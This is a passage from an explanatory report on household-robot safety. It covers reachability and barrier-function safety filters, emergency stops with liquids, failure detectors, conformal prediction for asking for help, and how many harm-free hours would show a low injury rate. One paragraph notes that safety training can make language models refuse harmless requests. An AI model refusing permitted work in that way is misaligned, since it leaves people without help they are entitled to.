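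Until robots can pass such a test, households can often arrange chores so that the robot doesn't need to remember what happened earlier. A robot that puts every used cloth straight into the laundry and takes a fresh one doesn't have to know where the last one has been. If the household keeps one board only for raw meat, the robot doesn't have to remember which board the chicken was on. This won't work for every task. A robot that gives someone their tablets has to know whether another carer gave them the same dose an hour ago, and it can't tell that from a camera image of the patient.

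## Can a safety layer keep a learned controller within bounds?

Nobody can inspect a network with billions of parameters and confirm that it will never swing an arm into someone. Many researchers therefore leave the learned policy unverified and try to verify a much smaller mechanism that can overrule it. A working mechanism protects people from the dangers it covers, however badly the policy behaves. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that Kim and colleagues describe, has seven billion parameters, while the simplest braking rule below needs only a speed, a delay and a braking rate.

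Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) say in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a safety layer should keep the robot safe with high probability, given what engineers know about the robot. It should also work with any learning method and intervene only when safety requires it.

### Which states are still safe?

Engineers begin with a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter, such as contact with a person. A state includes the robot's speed as well as its position. Ruling out only the failure set is not enough, because a robot 10 centimetres from a child and moving towards the child at 1 metre per second is still outside that set but is about to hit the child. Engineers therefore also define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the robot can still avoid failure.

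Suppose a robot approaches a standing person at speed v. Its brakes take effect after a delay τ and then slow it at a steady rate a. The distance it needs is:

d = vτ + v²/2a

At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², this gives:

1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.45 m

A filter can leave the policy alone until the gap shrinks to 0.45 metres and then brake. But on a wet floor the robot may manage only 1 m/s²:

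1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.70 m

A filter that uses the first figure still doesn't intervene until the gap is 0.45 metres, and the robot hits the person at about 0.7 m/s. This exceeds the contact limit of 0.54 m/s calculated earlier for an empty-handed 30 kg robot and an adult's chest. The filter's logic is sound, but the robot hits the person because one number about the floor is wrong.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

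The stopping formula is enough for a robot that moves in a straight line. For one that also turns, slips and gets pushed, engineers can compute the safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method treats safety as a game between the controller, which picks commands to avoid failure, and an imaginary opponent, which picks disturbances to cause it. The disturbances represent whatever the model of the robot leaves out, such as a patch of oil, and the engineer sets their limits.

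Lin, Peng and Bansal, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, set out the calculation:

1. A function l(x) gives the distance from state x to the failure set. It is positive outside the set and zero or negative inside.
2. The score of any run is the lowest value of l along the way. A score of zero or less means the robot failed.
3. The value V(x, t) is the score from state x at time t if the controller does as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible:

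   V(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of the lowest l between t and T

   Here u is the controller's commands, d is the disturbance and T is the end of the period considered.
4. The computer works backwards from T, where V equals l. It finds the earlier values by solving:

   min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with H = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d)

The function f models how the state changes. H is the highest rate at which the controller can raise V by changing the state, given the worst disturbance. The term l − V keeps V from exceeding l, the robot's present distance from failure. The safe set contains the states where V is above zero at the start. From any other state, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does.

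For the robot approaching a person, V is the gap minus the stopping distance. At a gap of 0.60 metres, V is 0.15 metres on the dry floor and −0.10 metres on the wet one. An engineer who wants one filter for both floors can let the disturbance include any braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s², so that the worst case is always the wet floor.

She can also allow for the person stepping towards the robot at 1 m/s. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop on the wet floor, so the person covers another 1.2 metres and the required gap grows to 1.9 metres. A robot that kept this distance could do little in a small kitchen while anyone was there.

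While V is positive, the filter passes on the policy's commands unchanged. At the edge of the safe set, it replaces the policy's command with the closest one that keeps V from falling. If the model and the assumed disturbance limits are correct and the robot starts in the safe set, the filter provably prevents failure.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Lin and colleagues describe their robot with only two coordinates and a heading, and their grid still has 600,000 points (100 × 100 × 60). An arm with seven joints needs 14 numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Even with only ten values for each number, the grid would have 100 trillion points. Engineers therefore use simplified models and treat whatever the models leave out as a disturbance, which makes the filter more cautious.

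### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The engineer writes down a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot is well inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. With the common choice α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, h can shrink no faster than e^(−γt), so it never drops below zero.

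For the approaching robot, a suitable function is:

h = g − 0.2 − v²/2a

The gap is g, and the 0.2 metres roughly allows for the delay. The gap shrinks at speed v, while braking at a rate b shortens the distance the robot still needs. This gives:

dh/dt = −v + vb/a

Putting this into the condition and rearranging shows how hard the robot must brake:

b ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

With a = 2 m/s² and γ = 2 per second, the filter requires no braking from a robot moving at 1 m/s when the gap is 0.95 metres. If the robot is still moving at that speed, the filter requires braking of at least 1 m/s² at 0.70 metres and the full 2 m/s² at 0.45 metres.

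The choice of γ affects what happens when the model is wrong. With γ = 2, the robot starts slowing early enough to stop roughly 10 centimetres short of the person even on the wet floor. With γ = 20, it doesn't start braking until the gap is 0.50 metres, and it hits the person. Avoiding the collision with γ = 2 is partly luck, since the guarantee assumes the dry floor. Still, a filter that slows the robot early leaves more margin for model error than one that brakes late, though it will often slow the robot near people unnecessarily.

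Finding a good h is hard. If h measured only the gap, a robot reaching the edge of the safe region at 1 m/s would have to stop instantly, which it cannot do. The engineer has to show that the robot can carry out the required command from every state at the edge. This is manageable for a braking robot and much harder for a humanoid leaning over a table with a pan in each hand.

### Switching to a fallback

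Engineers can also verify a single fallback, such as a controlled stop, and have the robot check before each command that the fallback would still work afterwards. If the robot checks every 0.1 seconds while moving at 1 m/s, it covers 0.1 metres between checks. On the dry floor it needs a gap of 0.45 metres at the next check, so it may continue only if the current gap is at least 0.55 metres. If the gap is smaller, the robot switches to the fallback immediately.

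Analysing a single manoeuvre, such as stopping, is often easier than computing the whole safe set. But the robot may stop when it could have steered around a person, because the check ignores other manoeuvres that would also avoid a collision.

Early experiments with learning robots often used a person as the fallback. In some helicopter projects, a trained pilot could take over at any time. Fisac and colleagues point out that handing control to a pilot is notorious for causing accidents. An automatic fallback can act without waiting for a remote operator to understand what is happening in the room.

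The fallback also has to suit what the robot is doing when the switch happens. Tsai and colleagues point out that abrupt braking can spill a hot drink and that letting go of an object can injure someone. A fallback that engineers have verified with the robot's hands empty may therefore be unsafe once the robot picks something up.

### Stopping with a full container

*Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026), from Aalto University in Finland, describes the water-carrying test mentioned earlier. Hynninen and Kyrki had a Franka robot arm carry an open cylinder 8 centimetres wide, with water 10 centimetres deep, and stopped the arm near the fastest point of its path, at about half a metre per second.

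The method treats the water as a 21-millimetre pendulum, which swings at the same rate as the surface sloshes. Twenty times a second, the software plans the next two seconds of motion, choosing the quickest stop that should keep the water's surface from tilting more than 5 degrees relative to the container. The robot can tilt the container as well as slow it down. Because the software keeps the plan up to date, the robot can start braking as soon as the emergency signal arrives.

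The researchers compared this with a stop that ignored the water, and then gave the software pendulums of the wrong length.

| Model of the water | Stopping time | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 s | 22.3° |
| Correct pendulum | 0.87 s | 5.3° |
| Pendulum 50% too long | 0.86 s | 8.1° |
| Pendulum 50% too short | 0.99 s | 1.8° |

The stop without a water model had the same penalty on jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) as the stop with the correct model, so general smoothness was not enough to prevent the spill. If both stops braked steadily, the safer one would add only about 3 centimetres of travel, which is worth it to avoid spilling hot coffee.

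The method also tolerated a fairly large error in the model, although it was less safe on the real arm than in simulation. With the pendulum 50% too long, the tilt was 5.5 degrees in simulation and 8.1 degrees on the real arm.

These results come from one path and one container. The method assumes that the liquid starts level relative to the container, and that the container is nearly full and has a simple shape. Hynninen and Kyrki note that ordinary coffee and beer mugs are often more complicated. Their software also treats every direction as equally safe, so it might choose a stop that carries the water towards a child.

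Sometimes the robot cannot stop without either hitting the child or spilling, and the engineer has to decide which limit matters more. Hynninen and Kyrki make the spill limit soft, meaning that the software may exceed it, with a large penalty, if it finds no better plan. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. That order is right for cold water, but a light bump may do less harm than spilling boiling soup, so the robot has to recognise what is in the pot to rank the limits correctly.

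### Updating the filter on an unfamiliar floor

Every filter described so far depends on a model, which may be inaccurate in a new home. Fisac and colleagues point out that if the designer assumes large model errors, the safe set shrinks and the robot can hardly move, but if she assumes small ones, the real error may exceed them and the guarantee no longer applies.

The framework estimates the model's error while the robot operates by comparing the robot's actual motion with the model's prediction. It estimates the difference with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of its estimate in each region. The software then recomputes the safe set with the new disturbance limits. If the observations stop matching the model, it applies the safe command early, even when the robot still has room under the old calculation.

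In a test of this method, a small quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, learned to fly up and down close to the ground without crashing, even though the safety calculation treated it as a simple point with mass. The test then added a fan that the model did not include. The drone backed away from the disturbed air when the check on the model's reliability was on, but without that check, even a cautious safety policy could let it hit the ground.

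On the wet floor, a household robot with such a framework could increase the stopping distance it allows from 0.45 to 0.70 metres, but only after braking there and measuring that it slows at 1 m/s². It would be safer to start with 0.70 metres and reduce it only after the robot has shown that it grips well.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the reachability calculation and the Gaussian process become very demanding for complicated robots. Lin and colleagues deal with this by doing the expensive part in advance. They built a filter for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with a laser scanner:

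1. They generated 1,000 floor plans with up to ten round obstacles and random limits on the disturbance, and computed V for each one.
2. They trained a neural network to predict V from a laser scan, the disturbance limits and the robot's position and heading.
3. In use, the software compares the robot's recent movement with what a simple model predicts over two seconds, and estimates the disturbance limits from the error.
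4. If the predicted V falls to 0.49 metres or less, the filter adjusts the speed and turning commands. Otherwise, the robot's own controller stays in charge.

The 0.49-metre margin allows for errors in the network's estimate of V. On the researchers' validation floor plans, the network overestimated V by more than this in at most 1% of cases. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 metres, which is wider than many doorways.

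They tested the filter with five controllers on a course of walls and round obstacles, running ten trials for each combination. For the slippery condition, they laid an oil-soaked tarpaulin just before the first obstacle. Agile But Safe, an earlier method included in the table below, learns its safety mechanism for one particular controller.

| Set-up | Collisions on the normal floor | Collisions on the slippery floor |
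|---|---|---|
| Five controllers, no filter | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| The same five with the new filter | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Agile But Safe with its own controller | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| That controller with the new filter | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Two of the five controllers used a planner that ignored obstacles, which makes the figures without a filter look especially bad. The improvement is still large, and was achieved without retraining the filter for each controller. This is useful to a company that updates its robot's policy every month.

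In simulations, the filter's effectiveness appeared to depend largely on estimating the disturbance. With a planner that ignored obstacles, the robot collided in 80% of 100 trials without the filter and 8% with it. Without the disturbance estimate, the collision rate rose from 8% to 79%.

But nine collisions in 50 trials is far too many for a robot that shares a slippery kitchen with a toddler. Lin and colleagues give several reasons for the remaining failures. The floor can be worse than the estimated limits, and the estimate takes time to adjust when the robot steps onto a new surface. The network also makes mistakes, and its error rate in a real building may differ from the rate on the validation floor plans.

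The filter also slowed the robot. In simulation, it was active 59% of the time with the fastest controller, whose average speed in successful runs fell from 2.10 to 1.22 m/s. In narrow corridors, the researchers had to remove the 0.49-metre margin and discard laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot, because the filter was otherwise too cautious. Homes often have hallways and cluttered rooms, so the setting that supported the 1% figure may be unusable where a household robot needs it most.

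### Filters that predict from camera images

Lin's filter only prevents collisions on a floor plan. Spills and falling objects are harder to prevent because no simple distance measures how close a robot is to causing a spill, and engineers rarely have an accurate model of how liquids or piles of objects will move.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the engineer's model with a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given action. The network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts the next one. A second network scores each latent state, giving failures such as a spill a negative score. The software then runs the reachability calculation on the world model's predictions.

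A learned safety filter is a promising way to cover hazards that nobody can write as an equation. A robot might learn that pulling a block from the bottom of a stack makes the stack collapse, and refuse to do it. A hand-written filter would need a model of the weight and friction of every block.

But the approach weakens the original reason for having a filter, because the small verified mechanism now relies on learned networks, which can be wrong about a kitchen that wasn't in their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that such a filter relies on the world model's predicted futures both in training and in use. If the model wrongly predicts that a full jug will stay upright, the filter will approve the movement even if its calculation is flawless. The filter therefore needs a separate way to detect when a scene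 is too unfamiliar for the model's predictions to be reliable.

### A separate mechanism or a safer policy?

Some researchers would rather train the policy itself to behave safely. As Kim and colleagues describe this view, developers should make safety a central goal of training.

The best argument for training safety into the policy is that a filter usually intervenes late and checks movements only against the limits its designers set. A well-trained policy can avoid creating the danger. It might half-fill a cup before carrying it past a toddler, or keep a knife pointed at the floor while crossing a room. Training can also cover hazards that nobody knows how to express as h(x). Jindal and colleagues used 200 training examples to reduce violations of a robot's physical limits, which suggests that training can work with little data. A safer policy should also need fewer interventions, so the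 filter would slow the robot less.

Training changes what a model usually does without ruling anything out. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) make this point about language models in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. They credit training on human feedback with substantial improvements but describe its guarantees as statistical, because the training data cover only a tiny part of the situations a model may meet. The training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Robots have the same problem, with the added danger that a bad decision goes straight to the motors.

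Kim and colleagues propose modular guardrails, separate mechanisms that monitor the robot and intervene when necessary. A decision gate checks the plan and can send it back for replanning. An action gate checks the motor commands and can change them before they reach the joints. The two gates address different mistakes, since a collision filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can is too slow to stop an arm in mid-swing.

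The best argument for this design, besides the independent updates mentioned earlier, is that the policy cannot bypass the final safety filter. The filter also doesn't depend on recordings of rare accidents, because an engineer can build in a speed limit before anyone gets hurt.

Separate modules have weaknesses too. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that many checking mechanisms are themselves learned and make errors, and that stacking them adds delay. The modules can also work against each other. For example, an abrupt stop can protect the arm but leave the lamp cord tight around the pitcher.

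A separate filter can miss the same dangers as the policy, much as a model checking its own plan does. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous movement in one task out of 1,000, and the filter misses one in ten of these. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10,000 tasks. But if the policy endangers a child because the camera missed her, a filter that uses the same camera will miss her too. Tsai and colleagues mention a design, FEARL, that partly addresses this by giving a small safety module its own sensor inputs.

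Kim and colleagues are right that physical limits such as speed, force and distance need a separate safety mechanism. Engineers can measure these quantities, and training alone cannot guarantee that a robot will stay within the limits. The case for a separate mechanism is weaker for semantic safety, such as judging whether a toy may go on the stove. The module used for these judgements is usually another learned model, so separating it makes it easier to update but doesn't guarantee that its answers are correct. A household robot needs training for these judgements as well as a filter for the physical limits.

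A company that relies on a filter should publish the braking rate, delay and load it assumed. Otherwise, a family with polished tile floors cannot tell whether the robot needs 0.45 or 0.70 metres to stop.

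## Can a robot tell when it is out of its depth?

If an unsupervised robot doesn't detect that it can no longer cope, it will keep going without asking a remote operator for help or triggering a fallback. Filters that predict from camera images also depend on the robot detecting this.

### What a robot can be unsure about

Suppose a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The robot may be unsure what the user wants, because she didn't say which bowl. It may be unsure what it sees, because a shiny bowl could be metal or glazed china. It may also be unsure what its action will do, because a wet bowl could slip from its gripper.

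Only the user can say which bowl she meant. To determine the material, the robot can look from another angle or ask her. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) describes one way of asking, in which the robot keeps every part of the image that could plausibly be the requested object and confirms these candidates with the user.

A robot that is unsure of its grip on a bowl could test the grip just above the counter, call an operator or leave the bowl where it is. Asking the user won't reveal whether the grip will hold, so *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) estimates what the person intends separately from how well each possible behaviour would serve that intention. Separating the two estimates made the model less overconfident about tasks the robot could not do, and the robot asked for help less often.

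### Why a network's confidence is a poor guide

Many networks assign a probability to each possible output. These probabilities would be a useful measure of the robot's confidence if they were calibrated, meaning that the network was right in 80% of the cases to which it gave 80%. Kim and colleagues note that they are often poorly calibrated under distribution shift, which is when a robot in a new home needs them.

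A model's confidence can be little better than chance at detecting failure. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, tested whether a vision-language-action model's output probabilities could distinguish failed runs from successful ones on a real robot arm. The score was the chance that a failed run looked more doubtful than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On tasks that the detectors had not been tuned on, four measures of the model's confidence scored between 46% and 54%.

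Another approach is to check whether the situation is unfamiliar instead of measuring confidence. This is fairly simple for a network trained to do one job at one workbench. It is harder for vision-language-action models, which usually build on models trained with images and text from the internet. The training data may include thousands of pictures of rugs and no recording of a robot carrying soup across one, so the rug is familiar as an object but not as a surface to walk on.

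Every home also differs from the training data in some way, so a detector that flags every difference would raise alarms constantly. *SAFE* reports that recent models succeed at about 80–90% of tasks they have trained on and 30–60% of new ones. A robot should therefore be more cautious with new tasks, but if it treated every one as a failure, it would lose much of what makes it general-purpose. The network can still produce a bad movement even in a familiar scene.

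### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns an unreliable confidence score into a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were by their own account the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" as a fifth, and reads off the model's confidence in each. The method then works as follows:

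1. Collect n calibration cases, which are example situations in which a person has marked the right option.
2. Give each case a score of one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, this is the 90th score.
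4. In a new situation, calculate one minus the model's confidence for every option, and keep those at or below the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every option the model gives a confidence of at least 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one to pick up. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

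Using the 90th score as the cutoff keeps the right option on the list 90% of the time, provided the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and within the cutoff. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, although a worse model produces longer lists and more questions.

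### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cases. If 95% of requests are about tidying and 5% are about medicines, the right option could be on the list in 92% of the tidying cases but only 52% of the medicine cases, and the average would still be 90%. A company should therefore calibrate the robot separately for dangerous tasks, with a much lower error rate.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and a new home can easily break this condition. If the calibration cases came from test kitchens with electric hobs and no children, they provide little evidence about how the robot will perform in a kitchen with a gas hob and a toddler. The real error rate there could be well above 10%, and the calculation would not show this.

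One remedy is to calibrate the robot again in each home. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting the cases with its owner, who would tell it what she meant. In their experiments, labelling 400 cases took about 1.5 hours for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. An owner might do this once, but she would need to repeat it after a baby arrived or the family moved house.

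Tasks with several steps cause a further problem because each action changes what the robot faces next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the assumption that cases are similar is less plausible in such sequences. KnowNo handles this by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the step at which the model assigned the least confidence to the right option. This accounts for the links between steps, but it does not help if the whole task takes place in an unfamiliar kind of home.

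### How often KnowNo asked for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One was an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, but the model had been told only some of those tastes. The other was a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where the instructions included the request about the bowl and the microwave.

| | Sorting toy food (50 trials) | Office kitchen |
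|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Robot chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Robot completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Robot asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |
| Completed the task when it never asked | 38% | 51% |

Asking the person was clearly helpful, and the plans met both targets. But in the kitchen the robot completed far fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm can carry it out. The guarantee also holds only if the model receives a correct description of the objects and the person answers correctly.

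The robots asked for help so often partly because the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose. An ordinary day of chores would probably need fewer questions. How often a robot asks also depends on the model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 in a test without the robot, the model favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. The plans still met the target, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

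### Detecting a failure while it happens

KnowNo chooses between written options before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model outputs movements, which a person cannot easily pick from a list, so researchers have built detectors that monitor the robot as it works.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents a detector that needs no recordings of failures, so nobody has to make a robot fail to train it. It uses conformal prediction to set a limit that changes during the task, and raises an alarm when a learned score passes that limit. But the tests used policies that each did a single task. When *SAFE* adapted the two best scores from that work to a model that does many tasks, they reached only 52% and 46% on unseen tasks with the real arm.

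*SAFE*'s own detector is a small network that reads the robot model's internal signals. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs from several tasks, hoping that failures at different tasks would produce similar signals. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision. On unseen tasks, its better version rated a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one 78% of the time on average in simulation, but no detector did so more than 64% of the time on the real arm, which is too weak for a detector that has to protect a child.

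Another weakness of the guarantee is that it does not cover missed failures, which matter more for safety than false alarms. The alarm threshold is based on successful runs, so conformal prediction limits only the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. Even this limit did not hold for unseen tasks in three of the five test settings, probably because those tasks differed from the calibration tasks.

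*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent detector that raises an alarm on either of two warning signs. The first is that the model's internal signals are far from those produced by its training data. The second is available because many robots compute a new chunk of movement before finishing the last one. If the new plan keeps conflicting with the unused part of the old one, the robot is probably in trouble. The detector needs no recordings of failures and adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

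The researchers tested the detector on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each policy. They scored it on a scale that rewards catching failures without raising false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with one robot model and between 0.63 and 0.96 with another. These results are encouraging, but a useless detector's score equals the share of runs that fail, so a high score is less impressive if the robot fails often. The researchers had also trained both models further for the tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on chores that are new to the robot.

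An alarm's timing matters as much as whether it sounds at all. Seligmann and colleagues combine timing and false alarms in a single index, which is useful for comparing detectors but doesn't measure how many seconds of warning a person would get. Disagreement between plans is often the more accurate sign, but it has to persist before it triggers the alarm, which delays the warning. It also doesn't work directly on robots that finish each chunk before computing the next, such as the Unitree humanoid described earlier.

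*SAFE* reports that in simulation its detector can raise an alarm early in a run, possibly before a person would say the robot had failed, which could give an operator time to step in. In a home, an alarm halfway through a task is too late if a kettle has already tipped over, so developers of household robots should report the time between the alarm and the first possible injury.

All these detectors predict task failure, not harm, so even a perfect one would stay silent about the knife left within a toddler's reach.

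### The cost of asking

A robot that performs 200 actions a day and flags 5% of them interrupts someone ten times a day. If two of the 200 actions would have gone wrong and the detector catches both, the other eight interruptions are unnecessary. After a few weeks, many owners would approve every request without looking, and KnowNo's guarantee would no longer apply because it assumes the owner answers correctly.

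Sending the requests to a remote operator shifts the work of answering them to the company. If each request takes two minutes, a robot that makes ten a day needs 20 minutes of an operator's time. An operator working an eight-hour shift could then serve at most 24 robots, and only if no two of them ever needed help at once.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a robot gains by asking an expert for help at the right moments. The researchers trained a network to estimate how far the robot's next movement would be from the expert's. If the estimate was too high, the expert took over for that decision. The results below are for one robot model, averaged over four sets of simulated tasks.

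| When the robot asked | Share of decisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When the model's own output was uncertain | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When the trained network predicted a large error | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The trained network's requests for help were much more useful than random ones, but the robot still needed help with half of its decisions and failed more than a quarter of its tasks. On the longest tasks, it asked for help with 66% of its decisions and completed only 43% of the tasks. Few families would put up with this, and a company would do better to have an operator steer the robot from the start.

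The expert in these tests was another trained policy, so they do not show how a tired or distracted person would respond. The robot needed less help after Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to its memory. But each update also changed the robot's behaviour, so they had to recalibrate the threshold with new runs. In a home, recalibration would require regular test runs, some of which would fail.

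Companies can make a robot's questions less of a burden by choosing when it asks and whom. The robot could ask about preferences before it starts a chore and remember the answers. It could send questions about a difficult grip to an operator, who is better able to help than the owner. It should also ask far more readily about a hot pan than about a towel, because a burn is much worse than an unnecessary question.

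### When the robot is confident and wrong

Suppose the only bowl on the counter is metal, but the software describes it to the language model simply as "bowl". The instruction then seems clear, only one option remains, and the robot puts the bowl in the microwave without asking. With an error rate of 10%, conformal prediction allows the right option to be missing from the list in one case in ten. The robot asks for help only if more than one option remains, so a person has no chance to stop it when the list contains a single wrong option.

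Failure detectors can miss such mistakes too. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss when a robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because the robot's signals look normal and its plans agree with each other. They warn against relying on the detector alone for safety around people. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a planner asks for help when it is uncertain, so it would not expose a planner that is certain and wrong.

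Similarly, if the robot doesn't notice the lamp cord looped around the pitcher, it has no reason to ask about what the user wants, what it sees or what lifting the pitcher will do.

Limits on speed, force and permitted tasks therefore have to apply however confident the robot is. Companies should also publish how often their robots made a dangerous mistake without first asking for help or raising an alarm. A robot that rarely asks for help may be capable, or it may be failing to detect its own mistakes.

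## How much testing would show that a robot is safe enough?

A robot that seriously injures someone once in many thousands of hours can run for months before anyone learns how dangerous it is. Before a company calls a robot safe, it has to know how many harm-free hours would rule out a given injury rate, and whether quicker tests can replace some of those hours.

### Three million hours without an injury

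Suppose serious injuries happen at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

To show that its robots seriously injure fewer than one person per million hours, a company with 1,000 robots working four hours a day would need:

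- 3 × 1,000,000 = 3,000,000 harm-free hours
- 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 hours of operation a day
- 3,000,000 / 4,000 = 750 days

If one person is seriously hurt along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or almost 1,190 days.

One serious injury per million hours is also not a very strict target. If a million households each ran a robot for four hours a day, that rate would mean 1,460 serious injuries a year. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower would take the same 1,000 robots more than 20 years.

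Today's evidence falls far short of this. The about 160 hours of cleaning reported for Tau Robotics would rule out only rates above one serious injury every 53 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

### Software updates and different homes

The calculation assumes that the robot stays the same, but companies keep retraining the networks that control their robots. Training a network to fold towels better can also change how the robot carries a kettle, and engineers cannot check for this by reading the new parameters. The old version's hours of safe operation are therefore only indirect evidence about the new version's safety.

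If the company with 1,000 robots releases a new policy every month, each version runs for about 120,000 hours. If a version causes no injuries in that time, the upper bound on its injury rate is 25 per million hours. The company would need 25,000 robots to collect three million hours before the next update.

The company could pool the hours from all versions. That is reasonable for judging how its robots have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next version, because a good average can hide one bad release.

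Differences between homes cause a similar problem. If only 5% of the three million hours were in homes with toddlers, the company has 150,000 hours of evidence about those homes, and the upper bound for them is 20 serious injuries per million hours.

A test of 1,000 robots in 1,000 homes covers only 1,000 sets of stairs, stoves and cupboards, however long the test lasts. Suppose one home in 2,000 has a gas tap that the robot can knock open. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 homes has one. With 30 homes, as in Figure's trials, there is a 21% chance of missing a feature found in one home in 20.

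### Testing in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without putting a real child at risk. In a physics-based simulator, engineers build the scene from 3D models and the software calculates how objects move and touch. The learned world models that some safety filters use can also serve as simulators, and can create a new scene from a photograph or a written description.

Physics-based simulators take a lot of work to set up and can get lighting, textures and friction wrong. World models are quicker to set up but sometimes predict things that could not happen. Sinha and colleagues also warn that world models predict poorly in situations missing from their training data. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, since few recordings show accidents such as a robot scalding someone.

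Simulators are fairly good at ranking robot models. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites SIMPLER, a simulator whose rankings of vision-language-action models matched those from real robots. A correct ranking helps a developer choose a model, but the simulated failure rates can still be badly wrong. If two models succeed in 99% and 98% of simulated trials but in only 90% and 80% of real ones, the ranking is right, but the simulated failure rates are a tenth of the real ones.

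Several methods described earlier, including *SAFE*'s failure detector and the gentle stop for an arm carrying water, did better in simulation than on real robots. A company should therefore treat a simulated failure rate as probably too low until it has checked the rate against real trials.

### Searching for failures

Most scenes in random tests are easy. In red teaming, testers deliberately look for hard ones, for example by rewording instructions or changing the scene until the policy fails. Sinha and colleagues say red teaming is standard practice for other AI systems but still new in robotics. A variant called predictive red teaming estimates, without running the robot, whether a change would make the policy fail.

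Testers can also start from a list of hazards. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, take the example of a humanoid putting a can on a table in a kindergarten:

1. They list what needs protection, including the children, and how each could come to harm. A child could be hit by a falling can.
2. They turn this into a scenario in which the robot leaves the can two centimetres from the edge and a running child bumps the table.
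3. They build a virtual classroom and vary the table, the can's weight and the lighting.
4. They label each placement as safe if the can is more than 10 centimetres from the edge, and train the robot's model on the labelled scenes.

The proposal comes from a company, SafePi.ai, and includes no results. It is a sensible way to test known hazards, but testers would not build scenes for hazards they had not thought of, such as a lamp cord around a pitcher.

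A recent self-driving study is better evidence that testing before release can expose a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. The software had only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that nobody had known the software would handle badly.

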